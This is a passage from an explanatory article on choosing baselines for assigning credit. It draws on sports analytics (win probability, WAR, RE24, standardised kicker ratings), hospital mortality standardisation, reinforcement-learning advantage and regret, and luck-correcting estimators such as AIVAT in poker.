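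Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect with an invented game simple enough for them to calculate the true win probability. The ball starts in the middle of a tiny field and moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays. A team scores when the ball reaches its opponent's end, and the ball then returns to the middle. Brill and colleagues simulated 4,101 games, trained a standard machine learning model on the results and compared its estimates with the true probabilities.

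The model was only as accurate as one trained on 56% as many plays, each from a different game. That share is the dataset's *effective sample size*. It fell to 31% when the researchers halved the number of games and rose to 84% when they doubled it, so the shared labels reduce it most when data are scarce. Training on all the plays was still better than training on one from each game. The researchers expect the share to be lower in real football, which has many more possible situations.

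The researchers also checked whether the usual margins of error are reliable. A common way to get one is the *bootstrap*, in which an analyst makes many new datasets by drawing at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and trains a model on each. The interval covering the middle 90% of the resulting estimates should contain the true value about 90% of the time. When the researchers drew individual plays, as if each were independent, the intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time. Drawing whole games, and then plays within them, raised this to 76%. They reached 90% only by drawing about a third as many games each time, which widened the average interval from 4.2 percentage points to 6.3. An analyst of real football can't make that adjustment with confidence, because nobody knows the true win probability.

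This uncertainty affects analysts' advice to coaches. On fourth down, a team's last attempt to gain the yards it needs, the coach can go for it, try a field goal or punt. Analysts publish the option with the highest estimated win probability, and many criticise coaches who choose another. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, trained 101 versions of a win probability model on resampled data and counted how many agreed on the best choice.

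In one of their examples, from a 2023 game against Indianapolis, New England trailed by four points in the third quarter and needed three yards for a first down, 17 yards from the end zone. A popular public model rated going for it a "strong" choice, worth 3.6 percentage points of win probability more than a field goal. Brill and his co-authors estimated the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −4 to +5, and the field goal came out ahead in 44% of their 101 models.

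A study of every fourth down from 2018 to 2022 counted a recommendation as confident if at least 83% of its models agreed with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. Of the recommendations, 48% were confident and 27% were uncertain. A recommendation can be confident even when the edge is small. In a 2022 game, punting was worth an estimated 1.3 points more to Baltimore than going for it, and the interval ran from 0 to 3, so no value in it favored going for it.

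Brill and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't penalise a coach for a choice when the recommendation is uncertain. Their results still support the old complaint that coaches are too cautious. When the recommendation was clear, coaches followed it 91% of the time if it was to kick, but only 49% of the time if it was to go for it. The uncertainty may be greater than estimated, since resampling can't reveal errors that all 101 models share, such as a missing input.

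### Why a calibrated model can misjudge individuals

A baseline is usually checked for calibration, but calibration only measures whether its estimates are right on average. It rains in Philadelphia on about 127 days a year, so a forecaster who announces a 35% chance of rain every day is calibrated. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* points out that this forecast is still terrible, because rainy days tend to come in clumps.

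*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate the two kinds of error. A forecast's expected loss is the sum of its calibration loss, its *grouping loss* and an irreducible part due to chance. With squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that received the same forecast.

The shots in the previous section, half with a 30% chance of going in and half with a 4% chance, show the difference. A model that rates them all at 17% has no calibration loss, but each forecast is off by 0.13, so its grouping loss is 0.13², or 0.0169. Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because it would move all the 17% forecasts together. The model needs information that distinguishes the two kinds of shot.

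A calibration chart also doesn't show how wrong the individual forecasts might be. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heads with 50% probability. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Multi-calibration can expose some of these errors, but only between groups that someone has defined.

Forecasts that look calibrated at each moment can still be wrong over the course of a game. In 2019 ESPN gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers, and the Bulls lost. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculated how often such losses should happen. If forecasts are ideal and change smoothly, and neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser should reach a 90% chance of winning at some point in about 11% of games (1/0.9 − 1).

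They then compared ESPN's published forecasts with this standard. They detected no excess of blown leads in 1,848 National Football League games. Of 8,276 National Basketball Association games, 6.3% had collapses so severe that they should occur in at most 5%, although earlier research had found ESPN's basketball forecasts broadly calibrated from update to update. If some of those leads were less safe than forecast, the players who lost them received too much blame and their opponents received too much credit for coming back.

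### How errors in the baseline become errors in credit

Suppose the baseline is an estimate of the state's value, V(s) + e(s), where V(s) is the true value and e(s) is the error. For an action that ends the task, such as a shot, the credit is the result minus this baseline, so the credit is wrong by −e(s). This holds whether an analyst fitted the baseline to old games or a learning program trained it as a critic, a model that estimates state values.

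When play continues, credit also depends on the estimate for the next state, so the error in credit is e(s′) − e(s). If every state in a football drive is overvalued by 0.1 points, the errors cancel on every play except the last, whose credit is 0.1 points too low. However the errors are divided among the plays, they sum to −e(s₀) over the drive, where s₀ is the state in which it began.

*The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows how this can distort cricketers' records. In Twenty20 cricket, each side bats once, for up to 120 balls, and the side batting second chases the other's total. Mishra calculated the chasing side's win probability from the balls left, the runs needed and the number of batters still to be dismissed. Batters and bowlers were then credited with win probability added, as batters and pitchers are in baseball.

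With an accurate baseline, the batters' total credit over many games should be about zero. Over 1,162 chases in the Indian Premier League, it was +62.3 wins. A side's credit over a chase is its result minus its estimated chance of winning at the start, so the model must have underrated chasing sides by an average of 62.3 / 1,162, or about 5 percentage points. This error raised the batters' credit and lowered the bowlers'.

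Mishra corrected the figures by subtracting the average change on all balls that began with a similar win probability. The error had been largest in close contests, and Virat Kohli had batted in many of them, so his total fell from 3.83 wins to 2.25. The total for Ravichandran Ashwin, a bowler, rose from 4.21 to 5.55.

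## Choosing whom to compare the player with

Even a perfectly accurate baseline is some particular player's expected result, so "better than expected" has no definite meaning until the analyst says which player. Suppose a kicker in American football makes 16 of 20 long field goal attempts. With invented figures, his record looks like this against five possible reference players:

| Reference player | Expected to make | Kicker's credit |
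|---|---|---|
| A freely available replacement | 12 | +4 |
| The average kicker in the league | 14 | +2 |
| The kickers who usually get such long attempts | 15 | +1 |
| The kicker himself, on his usual form | 17 | −1 |
| The best possible kicker | 18 | −2 |

A team deciding whether to sign the player should look at the first row, while his current coach, wondering whether he is injured, should look at the fourth.

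### Average players and replacements

The choice between an average player and a replacement matters most when analysts add up credit over a season. FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* compares two baseball hitters from 2012. Zack Cozart batted 600 times for Cincinnati and produced 8.1 fewer runs than an average hitter would have. Danny Worth, a Detroit reserve, hit worse than Cozart but batted only 90 times, so he finished just 2.9 runs below average. Comparing both players with the average therefore ranks Worth's season above Cozart's.

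Dividing by playing time puts Cozart and Worth in the right order, at −0.014 and −0.032 runs per turn at bat. But a rate doesn't reflect that Cozart filled a place in the line-up all season, and somebody had to fill it. A lower baseline takes that into account. If a replacement is 20 runs worse than average over 600 turns at bat, Cozart was 11.9 runs better than a replacement and Worth 0.1.

Tom Tango defined replacement level as the talent a team could get for the minimum salary, or by giving up very little in a trade. That leaves some room for judgement, and for years the two main baseball statistics sites used different levels in their versions of wins above replacement (WAR). The pitcher Jack Morris had a career WAR of 39.3 on Baseball-Reference and 56.9 on FanGraphs. According to FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level*, both sites rated him slightly above average, and the gap came from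 their different replacement levels. FanGraphs assumed that a team of replacement-level players would win about 26% of its games, and Baseball-Reference assumed 32%.

In 2013 the sites agreed that a team of replacement-level players would win 29.4% of its games, or 47.7 in a 162-game season. The change altered players' totals in proportion to their playing time, regardless of how well they played (Sports Reference, 2013). FanGraphs checked the new level against 628 players with at least 6,000 turns at bat and found that all but one were above it. Such players should be above it, because a team would be unlikely to keep someone for a decade if it could find a better player for almost nothing.

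Some analysts still prefer to compare players with the average. SABR's *Baseball Player Won-Lost Records* argues that the average can be measured, while replacement level is more of a theoretical concept. FanGraphs accepts that an average baseline suits some questions, such as whether a part-time player has played well enough to deserve more playing time. If every player or AI agent attempts the same number of equally weighted tasks, lowering the baseline by a fixed amount per task raises every total equally and doesn't change the ranking.

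### Giving the same attempts to someone else

Analysts also have to choose which situations the reference player faces, and they can do so in more than one way. In *The Counterfactual Combine*, Susmann and D'Alessandro (2026) treat the problem as causal and ask what would have happened if someone else had taken an attempt. They borrow their methods from the evaluation of hospitals, some of which admit much sicker patients than others.

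Let p(a, x) be player a's success rate in state x, and let p(x) be the success rate of everyone who takes attempts in that state. Susmann and D'Alessandro define three measures:

- Direct standardisation gives player a every attempt in the league. His score is the average of p(a, x) over all players' attempts.
- Indirect standardisation keeps player a's own attempts and reassigns each one to the kind of player who usually takes it. His score is his actual success rate minus the average of p(x) over his own attempts.
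- Performance above random replacement also keeps his own attempts, but every player in the league is equally likely to take each one. With m players, his score is his actual success rate minus the average, over his own attempts, of [p(1, x) + … + p(m, x)] / m.

The "random replacement" is a random member of the league, not the minimum-salary player of baseball's WAR.

Indirect standardisation and random replacement differ when coaches give hard attempts to good players. Suppose only two kickers try very long field goals. One takes 90% of the attempts and makes 80% of his kicks, and the other makes 50%. The indirect baseline is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%, while the random replacement baseline is 65%, the simple average of the two rates. An ordinary expected goals model in soccer is an indirect baseline, and Davis and Robberechts's correction for good finishers moved it towards random replacement.

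All three measures depend on the assumption of *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that among attempts that look the same in the records, who took the attempt is unrelated to how hard it really was. The striker who gets only the crowded shots breaks this assumption if the records don't show how crowded each shot was. The recorded data alone can't show whether the assumption holds.

They also need *overlap*, which statisticians call positivity. Each player whose success rate enters the calculation must have had some chance of facing the situation. Direct standardisation requires that the player could have faced every kind of attempt in the league. If a kicker has never kicked outdoors in cold weather, the data contain no direct evidence of how he would do there. Random replacement requires that everyone else could have faced the kinds of attempts the player took.

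Indirect standardisation needs almost no overlap, because the league's attempts of each kind always include the player's own. But if he is the only one who takes some kind of attempt, the method compares him with himself and gives him a credit of zero for it, however good he is.

Weak overlap makes direct standardisation imprecise even where it's possible. If a kicker takes only 1% of the league's kicks of a certain type, the estimate gives each of his kicks of that type a weight of 100, so a single lucky kick can change his score a lot.

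### Kickers and batters

Susmann and D'Alessandro first applied the measures to National Football League field goals from 2013 to 2023. They kept the 46 kickers with at least 100 attempts, who made 85.3% of their 9,786 kicks. The recorded state consisted of distance, stadium type, playing surface, temperature, wind and whether the kick came in the last 30 seconds of the game.

Direct standardisation ranked Evan McPherson first, followed by Tyler Bass and Justin Tucker. The 95% interval for Bass's standardised success rate lay entirely above his actual rate, which suggests that he had faced harder kicks than most. Phil Dawson came last, though the data could not distinguish him from many of the others and covered only the end of his career.

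On the other two measures, several kickers were significantly above expectation and none was significantly below it, not even Dawson. Tucker was above expectation on both. Susmann and D'Alessandro point out that teams don't keep poor kickers for long, but this can explain only part of the result, because indirect credit has to average zero over all the kicks in the data. Some kickers must have fallen short to balance Tucker and the others, but none by enough for the study to detect.

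The measures also compare Bass with different people. Random replacement counts all the kickers equally. The indirect measure gives more weight to kickers such as Stephen Gostkowski, who also played his home games on artificial turf, than to Dawson, who played his on grass.

The second study covered 40,107 at-bats by 84 regular players in the 2025 baseball season. The only outcome was whether the batter got a hit. The state included the number of outs, the pitcher's throwing hand and several measures of his quality. Aaron Judge, Freddie Freeman and Bo Bichette had the highest directly standardised batting averages.

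Here the adjustment made little difference, and all 84 intervals contained the player's actual average. The batters had faced very similar mixes of pitching. The estimated probability that a given batter took a given at-bat averaged 0.0119, or one in 84, and three-quarters of the estimates lay between 0.0110 and 0.0127. The main exception was Bryce Harper, who faced the lowest share of right-handed pitchers, so the indirect measure compares him more with other batters who faced many left-handers.

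Unlike the kickers, several batters were significantly below expectation on the indirect and random replacement measures. A team may keep a weak hitter because he fields well, but a kicker has little to offer besides kicking.

The baseball results call for more caution than the football ones. The state left out the ballpark, and a regular plays half his games in his home park, so a batter whose home park favours hitters gets credit for the park's effect. The target also counted a home run the same as a single, so Kyle Schwarber ranked outside the top 20 despite hitting 56 home runs.

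### Why players with different chances are hard to rank

Direct standardisation tests every player on the same attempts, so analysts can rank the results. They can't safely do so with the other two measures, which test each player on his own attempts. Suppose Cruz and Dale are two kickers in a large league. Cruz is slightly better at both distances, but his team gives him mostly short kicks, while Dale's team gives him mostly long ones:

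| | League | Cruz | Dale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, short kicks | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Success rate, long kicks | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| Short kicks taken | | 80 | 20 |
| Long kicks taken | | 20 | 80 |
| Kicks made | | 88 | 78 |
| Kicks the league would make | | 89 | 71 |
| Indirect credit | | −1 | +7 |
| Direct rate, half short and half long | 80% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The indirect measure puts Cruz eight kicks behind Dale, even though Cruz is the better kicker at both distances. Both men are worse than the league at short kicks and better at long ones, so whoever takes more long kicks looks better. Each score correctly compares a kicker with the league on the kicks he took. Dale, for example, made seven more than the league would have made from the same spots. But it is a mistake to use the scores to rank the two kickers against each other.

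The mix of kicks would not matter if each player's edge over the league were the same at every distance. When edges vary, the problem also affects season totals of value added, such as RE24, because they compare each player with the league in the states he happened to face.

Hospital statisticians have measured how much this matters in practice. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) begins with an invented example of two hospitals whose death rates match for urgent patients and also for non-urgent patients. One admits mostly urgent patients and the other mostly non-urgent ones. On a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected, the first scores 61 and the second 136.

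They then recalculated the scores of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had admitted the average share of urgent patients. The scores changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved between the better, worse and as-expected groups. Adjusting to an average mix of patients' other illnesses made more difference. Eight hospitals changed group, and one hospital's score rose from 95 to 123, which dropped it from 23rd place to 57th. So an indirect ranking that is roughly right overall can still badly misjudge an individual hospital.

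*Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (McClean, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a minimum standard for scores used to compare competitors. A competitor that does better than another in every kind of case must get a higher score, and competitors that do equally well in every kind of case must get equal scores. Indirect standardisation does not meet this standard, as Cruz and Dale show. McClean and colleagues prove that a score can meet it, and be estimated from the data, only if there are some cases that every competitor had a chance of handling.

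Their remedy is to let only those shared cases affect the difference between the scores. If Dale's team never lets him try very short kicks, an analyst can still compare him with Cruz on the longer ones. The comparison doesn't cover very short kicks, but it's fair for the longer ones.

Even a measure that meets the standard depends on some mix of cases, and the mix can decide the ranking when neither player is better at everything. Suppose a third kicker, Eads, makes 99% of short kicks and 60% of long ones. If 80% of the kicks are short, Eads makes 91% overall and Dale makes 87%. If only 20% are short, Dale leads by 78% to 68%. Susmann and D'Alessandro suggest that a team's manager could use the mix of attempts his own team faces.

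Real situations differ in many more ways than distance, and few players have enough attempts of every kind. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013) faced a similar problem in *Direct risk standardisation*, with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics at 146 English hospitals. They used a model to predict each patient's risk, grouped patients with similar risks and then compared the hospitals' death rates as if each had treated the same mix of groups. An analyst could group shots by expected goals in the same way, but a header and a long-range shot with the same chance of going in would then count as the same task, even for a striker who is good at only one of them.

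### The agent's usual play and the best play

In reinforcement learning, the usual reference player is the agent itself, because advantage compares an action with the state value under the agent's current policy. Regret compares the action with V*(s), the state value under the optimal policy, so the action can at best match that value.

Suppose a coding agent inherits a program that fails a test, and its next choice determines its chance of fixing the program:

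| Choice | How often the agent picks it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole module | 60% | 20% |
| Patch the failing line | 30% | 50% |
| Find the cause first | 10% | 80% |

The agent's usual chance of success is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.35. Patching the line has a 0.5 chance of success, so its advantage is +0.15. The best option has a 0.8 chance, so the regret of patching is 0.30.

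Rewarding the patch would improve this agent, which usually does something worse. But the credit depends on how the agent behaves now. If it learns to find the cause 90% of the time and patches the line the other 10%, its usual chance of success rises to 0.77. The same patch then has an advantage of −0.27, while its regret is still 0.30.

An agent's own policy can't be the baseline for comparing it with other agents, because every agent's average advantage under its own policy is zero, just as LeBron James's average change in expected possession value is zero. Regret allows comparisons, but calculating it requires the optimal value function, V*, which nobody knows for most real tasks.

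Most methods for training language models use the current policy's baseline, but *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses an optimal one. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, estimate it in the same way, from a group of G attempts at one problem with rewards r₁ to r_G:

V̂* = β ln[(exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_G/β)) / G]

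The setting β moves the baseline between the average attempt and the best one. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for each success. With a very large β, the baseline is the average reward, 0.25. At β = 0.2 it is 0.73, and as β approaches zero it approaches 1. In these three cases, a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75, 0.27 or almost 0, and a failed one gets −0.25, −0.73 or almost −1.

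In this formula, the "optimal" policy is the one that does best after subtracting a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the attempts, and β sets the size of the penalty. If all eight attempts fail, the estimated baseline is zero, even if a better model would solve the problem every time.

A trainer can also use a reference that is neither the agent nor the best possible player. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained language models on mathematics problems and credited each step of a solution by how much it changed a different policy's chance of reaching the right answer. One of their reference policies makes K attempts to finish the solution and succeeds if any of them is right. If the agent's chance of success from some point is q, this reference's chance is 1 − (1 − q)^K.

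A step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3 is worth 0.20 if the reference gets one attempt. With four attempts, the reference's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step is worth 0.42. With 32 attempts, the reference would nearly always succeed without the step, so the step is worth only 0.03. A very weak reference also gives useful steps little credit, because it fails with or without them.

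Setlur and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. When they used these scores to guide a small model's search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For the largest model they tested, a weaker model was a better reference than the model itself. So the strongest available player isn't necessarily the most informative comparison.

A suitable reference can be hard to find when the agent never succeeds. In one such case, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested references that gave steps non-zero credit about 50% to 60% of the time. They still didn't help, probably because steps that were progress for the reference were not progress for the agent.

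### Giving everyone the same start

Some competitions avoid most of these difficulties by having everyone play from the same position. In ordinary bridge, a pair with strong cards will usually beat a pair with weak ones. In duplicate bridge, the organisers pass each deal from table to table and score each pair against the other pairs that held the same cards. A pair that loses 50 points on a deal where the others lost 300 has done well.

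When two pairs in duplicate bridge start from the same state s, subtracting one result from the other removes V(s), so nobody has to estimate what the cards were worth. Overlap holds because the organisers decide who plays which deals. Even features of the deal that nobody recorded are the same for both pairs. But the pairs face different opponents, and a pair's score depends on how good the rest of the field is.

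An evaluator can do the same with AI agents by saving a state partway through a task, including the files, the conversation so far and any running programs. Each agent then makes several attempts from a fresh copy. Suppose one agent finishes an inherited program in 14 of 20 runs and another in 9 of 20. Both inherited the same program, so the 25-point difference can't be due to an easier start, but its standard error is about 15 points, so it could be due to chance. The evaluator needs more runs or more saved states.

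Training can also use identical starts. Setlur and colleagues estimated how promising a partial solution was by having a model complete it many times. *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes a version for an agent that operates web pages. The agent proposes several actions from the same recorded state, and a second model uses the screenshot and the history to judge whether each action would advance the task. Judging the actions without carrying them out saves time, but the comparison is only as good as the second model's judgement.

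The evaluator still has to choose which states to save, and that choice can favour one agent just as the mix of short and long kicks favoured Eads or Dale. For example, if all the saved programs are one agent's unfinished work, its rivals must first understand code in an unfamiliar style. Taking states from several agents' work and reporting the results separately for each source would show whether this matters.

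## Separating the decision from the luck that followed

Starting every agent from the same state makes their inherited circumstances equal, but chance still affects the results of their choices. Value added has the same weakness because it does not adjust for chance events after the action.

The action value, Q(s,a), makes it possible to separate the two. Adding it to the formula for value added and subtracting it again changes nothing, but lets us regroup the terms:

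r + V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [r + V(s′) − Q(s,a)]

The left-hand side is value added. On the right, Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage, and r + V(s′) − Q(s,a) is the *transition luck*, the part of value added that comes from chance after the agent chooses its action. Since Q(s,a) is the average of r + V(s′) over the action's possible outcomes, transition luck averages zero for every action, good or bad.

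With a runner on first base and nobody out, a baseball team has 0.90 expected runs. The runner can try to steal second base by running there while the pitcher throws to the batter. If he makes it, his team's expected runs rise to 1.14. If the fielders get him out, they fall to 0.27. Suppose he succeeds 85% of the time if he waits for a slow pitch, and 60% of the time if he goes on the first pitch. Waiting then has an action value of 0.85 × 1.14 + 0.15 × 0.27, or 1.01, while going on the first pitch has an action value of 0.79.

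| Choice | Result | Value added | Advantage | Transition luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a slow pitch | Safe | +0.24 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Waits for a slow pitch | Out | −0.63 | +0.11 | −0.74 |
| Goes on the first pitch | Safe | +0.24 | −0.11 | +0.35 |
| Goes on the first pitch | Out | −0.63 | −0.11 | −0.52 |

On value added, a reckless attempt that works scores 0.87 runs higher than a careful one that fails, but on advantage it scores 0.22 runs lower. Over enough attempts, careful ones would also average higher on value added, but it would take about 24 attempts of each kind before the expected gap between the averages was twice its standard error.

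Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, interpret the advantage as the causal effect of an action, compared with what would normally have happened. Someone evaluating a decision wants to know that effect. But Q(s,a) depends on the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen, and in real cases someone has to estimate those probabilities.

### Baseball's two answers

Baseball analysts have two ways to value a hit. RE24 credits the batter with the change in expected runs in the situation he actually faced. *Linear weights* give each type of event its average value, regardless of the situation. Powers's *Base-Out Run Expectancy and Linear Weights* (2024) calculates these weights by averaging the change in expected runs across all home runs in the data and crediting every home run with that average. It does the same for singles, walks, strikeouts and other types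 of event.

The same play can be worth much more with runners on base than with the bases empty. In FanGraphs' *RE24*, the analyst Tom Tango values a home run at exactly 1 run with the bases empty and 1.92 with runners on. A single and a walk are each worth 0.29 with the bases empty, but with runners on the single is worth 0.73 and the walk only 0.42.

The case for linear weights is that a batter doesn't control how many teammates are on base when he comes up. If he hits equally well in every situation, it is luck whether his home runs come with the bases full or empty, and averaging removes that luck. Powers calls linear weights the more stable measurement for this reason, and RE24 the better description of what happened.

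Tango prefers RE24 for long careers because batters adapt to the situation. With a runner on third and one out, a strikeout lowers expected runs by 0.60 and any other out by only 0.22, since the runner can often score on a ball in play. So the pitcher tries harder to get a strikeout and the batter to avoid one. Linear weights don't account for these adjustments. Tango's extreme example is a batter who hits .500 with the bases empty and never reaches base with runners on. His RE24 is negative, even though his overall average is a respectable .275.

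By linear weights, Tony Gwynn and Jim Rice were both 392 runs better than average over their careers, but by RE24, Gwynn was 551 runs better and Rice 247. Tango attributes Rice's lower RE24 figure to double plays, in which one ground ball produces two outs.

Opportunity can also explain part of such a gap. Hits are worth more with runners on, so a good hitter whose manager bats him behind teammates who often reach base will collect extra RE24 even if he hits no better in those situations. Tango suggests that if situational hitting is a real skill, past RE24 should predict future RE24 better than past linear weights do.

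Powers argues that analysts don't have to choose. They can start with a player's linear weights and add back part of the difference between the two measures. The part to add back is

n / (n + k)

where n is the number of turns at bat and k is the variance of the luck in one turn divided by the variance of true situational skill among players. This is *regression to the mean*. A small sample tells us little about the player, so the estimate stays close to the average, which here is no situational skill at all.

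In Powers's example, a batter has 30 runs by linear weights and 60 by RE24 over 1,000 turns at bat. The luck in one turn has a variance of 0.2, and situational skill has a standard deviation of 0.01 runs per turn, so k is 0.2 / 0.01², or 2,000. The batter keeps a third of the 30-run difference, which gives him 40 runs. If the standard deviation of skill were 0.02, k would be 500 and he would keep two-thirds, which would give him 50. His credit therefore depends heavily on how much players are assumed to differ in situational skill. The assumption matters less over a career as long as Gwynn's, roughly 10,000 turns, where a batter would keep five-sixths of his extra runs even with a standard deviation of 0.01.

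Neither measure isolates the batter's decision or even the quality of his contact. A hard line drive at a fielder counts as an out in both, and a weak ball that drops between two fielders counts as a single. Expected goals in soccer remove more of this luck because a shot's value doesn't depend on whether it went in.

### Removing the luck of the cards

Poker is an easier case because the evaluator knows the exact chance of every card. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages, with betting between stages. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes a hand in which Alice has two jacks and Bob has a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two sixes, and Alice loses nine small bets (the unit of betting in the early rounds). But she had started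 with much better cards, and her caution at the end saved her a bet that most players would have lost, so Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that she outplayed Bob.

Dealing the same cards to several players, as in duplicate bridge, would remove the luck of the starting hands, but not the luck of the shared cards dealt afterward. Another traditional method compares a player's choices with the best ones she could have made if she had seen her opponent's cards. This comparison is biased, because anyone would do better if they could see those cards.

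Zinkevich and colleagues propose the *advantage sum*, which corrects the result for every chance event. The evaluator needs a value function V, which estimates how much the player will win from each position. For each card dealt, the evaluator adds to the result the average of V over all the cards that could have come, then subtracts V for the position after the card that did come. This correction is transition luck with its sign reversed.

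Suppose a player has a 20% chance of drawing a last card that wins her 10 chips, and otherwise wins nothing. An accurate value function gives 10 for the good card and 0 for the others, an average of 2. A very inaccurate one might rank the cards backwards, giving 1 for the good card and 5 for the others, an average of 4.2.

| | Good card (20%) | Other card (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual winnings | 10 | 0 | 2 |
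| Corrected with accurate values | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrected with backwards values | 13.2 | −0.8 | 2 |

The average is 2 in every row. The correction subtracts one of the value function's numbers and adds back their average, so it averages zero over many hands, whatever those numbers are. Zinkevich and colleagues prove this for any value function, provided the card probabilities are right. They also prove that with accurate values, no other unbiased estimate based on the same known probabilities has a lower variance. A bad value function therefore leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier, as in the last row.

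One test of the method used a value function based on an expert's betting rules. In 70,000 hands that a poker program played against itself, the standard deviation fell from 4.9 small bets per hand to 2.1. In 10,000 hands between the program and a human expert, it fell from 5.5 to 2.0, so an evaluator would need about a seventh as many hands for the same precision. Establishing that the expert was winning took about 800 hands based on money alone and 100 with the correction.

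Chance in poker comes from the players' choices as well as the cards. Good players bluff unpredictably, so a program chooses some of its actions at random. *AIVAT*, short for action-informed value assessment tool (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), extends the correction to these choices. If the evaluator knows that a program bluffs 30% of the time in some position, then whether it bluffed this time is a chance event with known probabilities, like the next card. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the program might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held.

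AIVAT therefore measures the program's whole strategy. It averages out the program's random choices, which removes the advantage of those choices along with the luck that followed, so it can't show whether a particular bluff was wise. A coach reviewing one hand would want to correct for the cards but not for the player's choices.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The standard deviation was 25.96 chips per hand for the raw winnings, 21.29 after correcting for the cards alone and 8.10 with AIVAT. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as the raw winnings do. Needing fewer hands matters when the opponents are people. In a 2015 match, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico and beat it by a margin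 that poker players consider huge, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

The value function in that test was poor because it came from a simplified game in which most hands looked alike. Burch and colleagues also tried a miniature version of poker for which they could calculate the true value. When the value function matched the way both players played, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% using one player's strategy. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, AIVAT cut it by only 75%, but the estimate of 0.691 chips per hand was still close to the true value of 0.694. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT reduced the variance even more when used with DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

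The correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. In 10,000 hands against professionals, the program Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, use the same hands to show how an evaluator could abuse the method. By fitting value functions to the hands being evaluated, they obtained overwhelming statistical significance for the claim that every player had won, and also for the claim that every player had lost. The guarantee against bias holds only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the data.

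Kim and Sandholm also suggest giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. They didn't know Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. Without weighting, correcting with their own value function raised the standard error from 88 for the raw winnings to 99. Weighting lowered it to 75. They report needing 43% fewer hands, but that is relative to the unweighted correction, and the reduction relative to the raw winnings is about 27%. Weighting can also introduce some bias.

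### Learning what counts as luck

Most tasks don't come with known probabilities, so a learning program has to estimate them. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who buy lottery tickets. Each picks some favourite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. Their choices were equally good, so the whole difference is luck. To generalise this, Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the actions of an imaginary second agent, which they call nature. After the agent acts, nature chooses the next state, and nature's advantage is the transition luck. Over a whole task, ignoring discounting,

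return = V(s₀) + sum of advantages + sum of transition luck

where s₀ is the starting state. They call the advantages skill.

The method trains a network to estimate all three parts at once, so that they add up to the returns in the data. Many splits would add up correctly, so the method imposes two conditions. In every state, the advantages must average zero over the policy's usual choices, and for every action, the luck must average zero over the action's possible outcomes. Applying the condition on luck requires the probability of each outcome, which the method learns with a separate network that sorts outcomes into 16 types.

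The equation holds for any sequence of actions, whoever chose them. The agent can therefore learn from games that earlier versions of itself played, even though it would now play them differently. Pan and Schölkopf tested this on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. They compared their full method with a version that assumed there was no luck and another that corrected for neither luck nor the earlier choices of action. These are the average scores over 20 training runs, when the program learned from stretches of 32 steps:

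| Game | Random outcomes? | No correction | Advantage only | Advantage and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Yes | 2.0 | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | Yes | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 4.0 | 822 | 1,225 |
| Breakout | No | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | No | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 |

Estimating luck helped in all three games with random outcomes, while in Breakout the difference was within the noise. However, it raised the training time from about 2 hours to 15.

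A follow-up paper, *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026), reduces the computation the method needs and extends it to games in which the agent can't see everything. The new version replaces the current state with the agent's memory of what it has seen and done, and predicts a compressed summary of the next screen instead of the screen itself. On 47 full Atari games, the new agent matched Rainbow, a well-known earlier program, with a tenth of the training data. Its average normalised score was 2.79, or 1.75 without the luck term.

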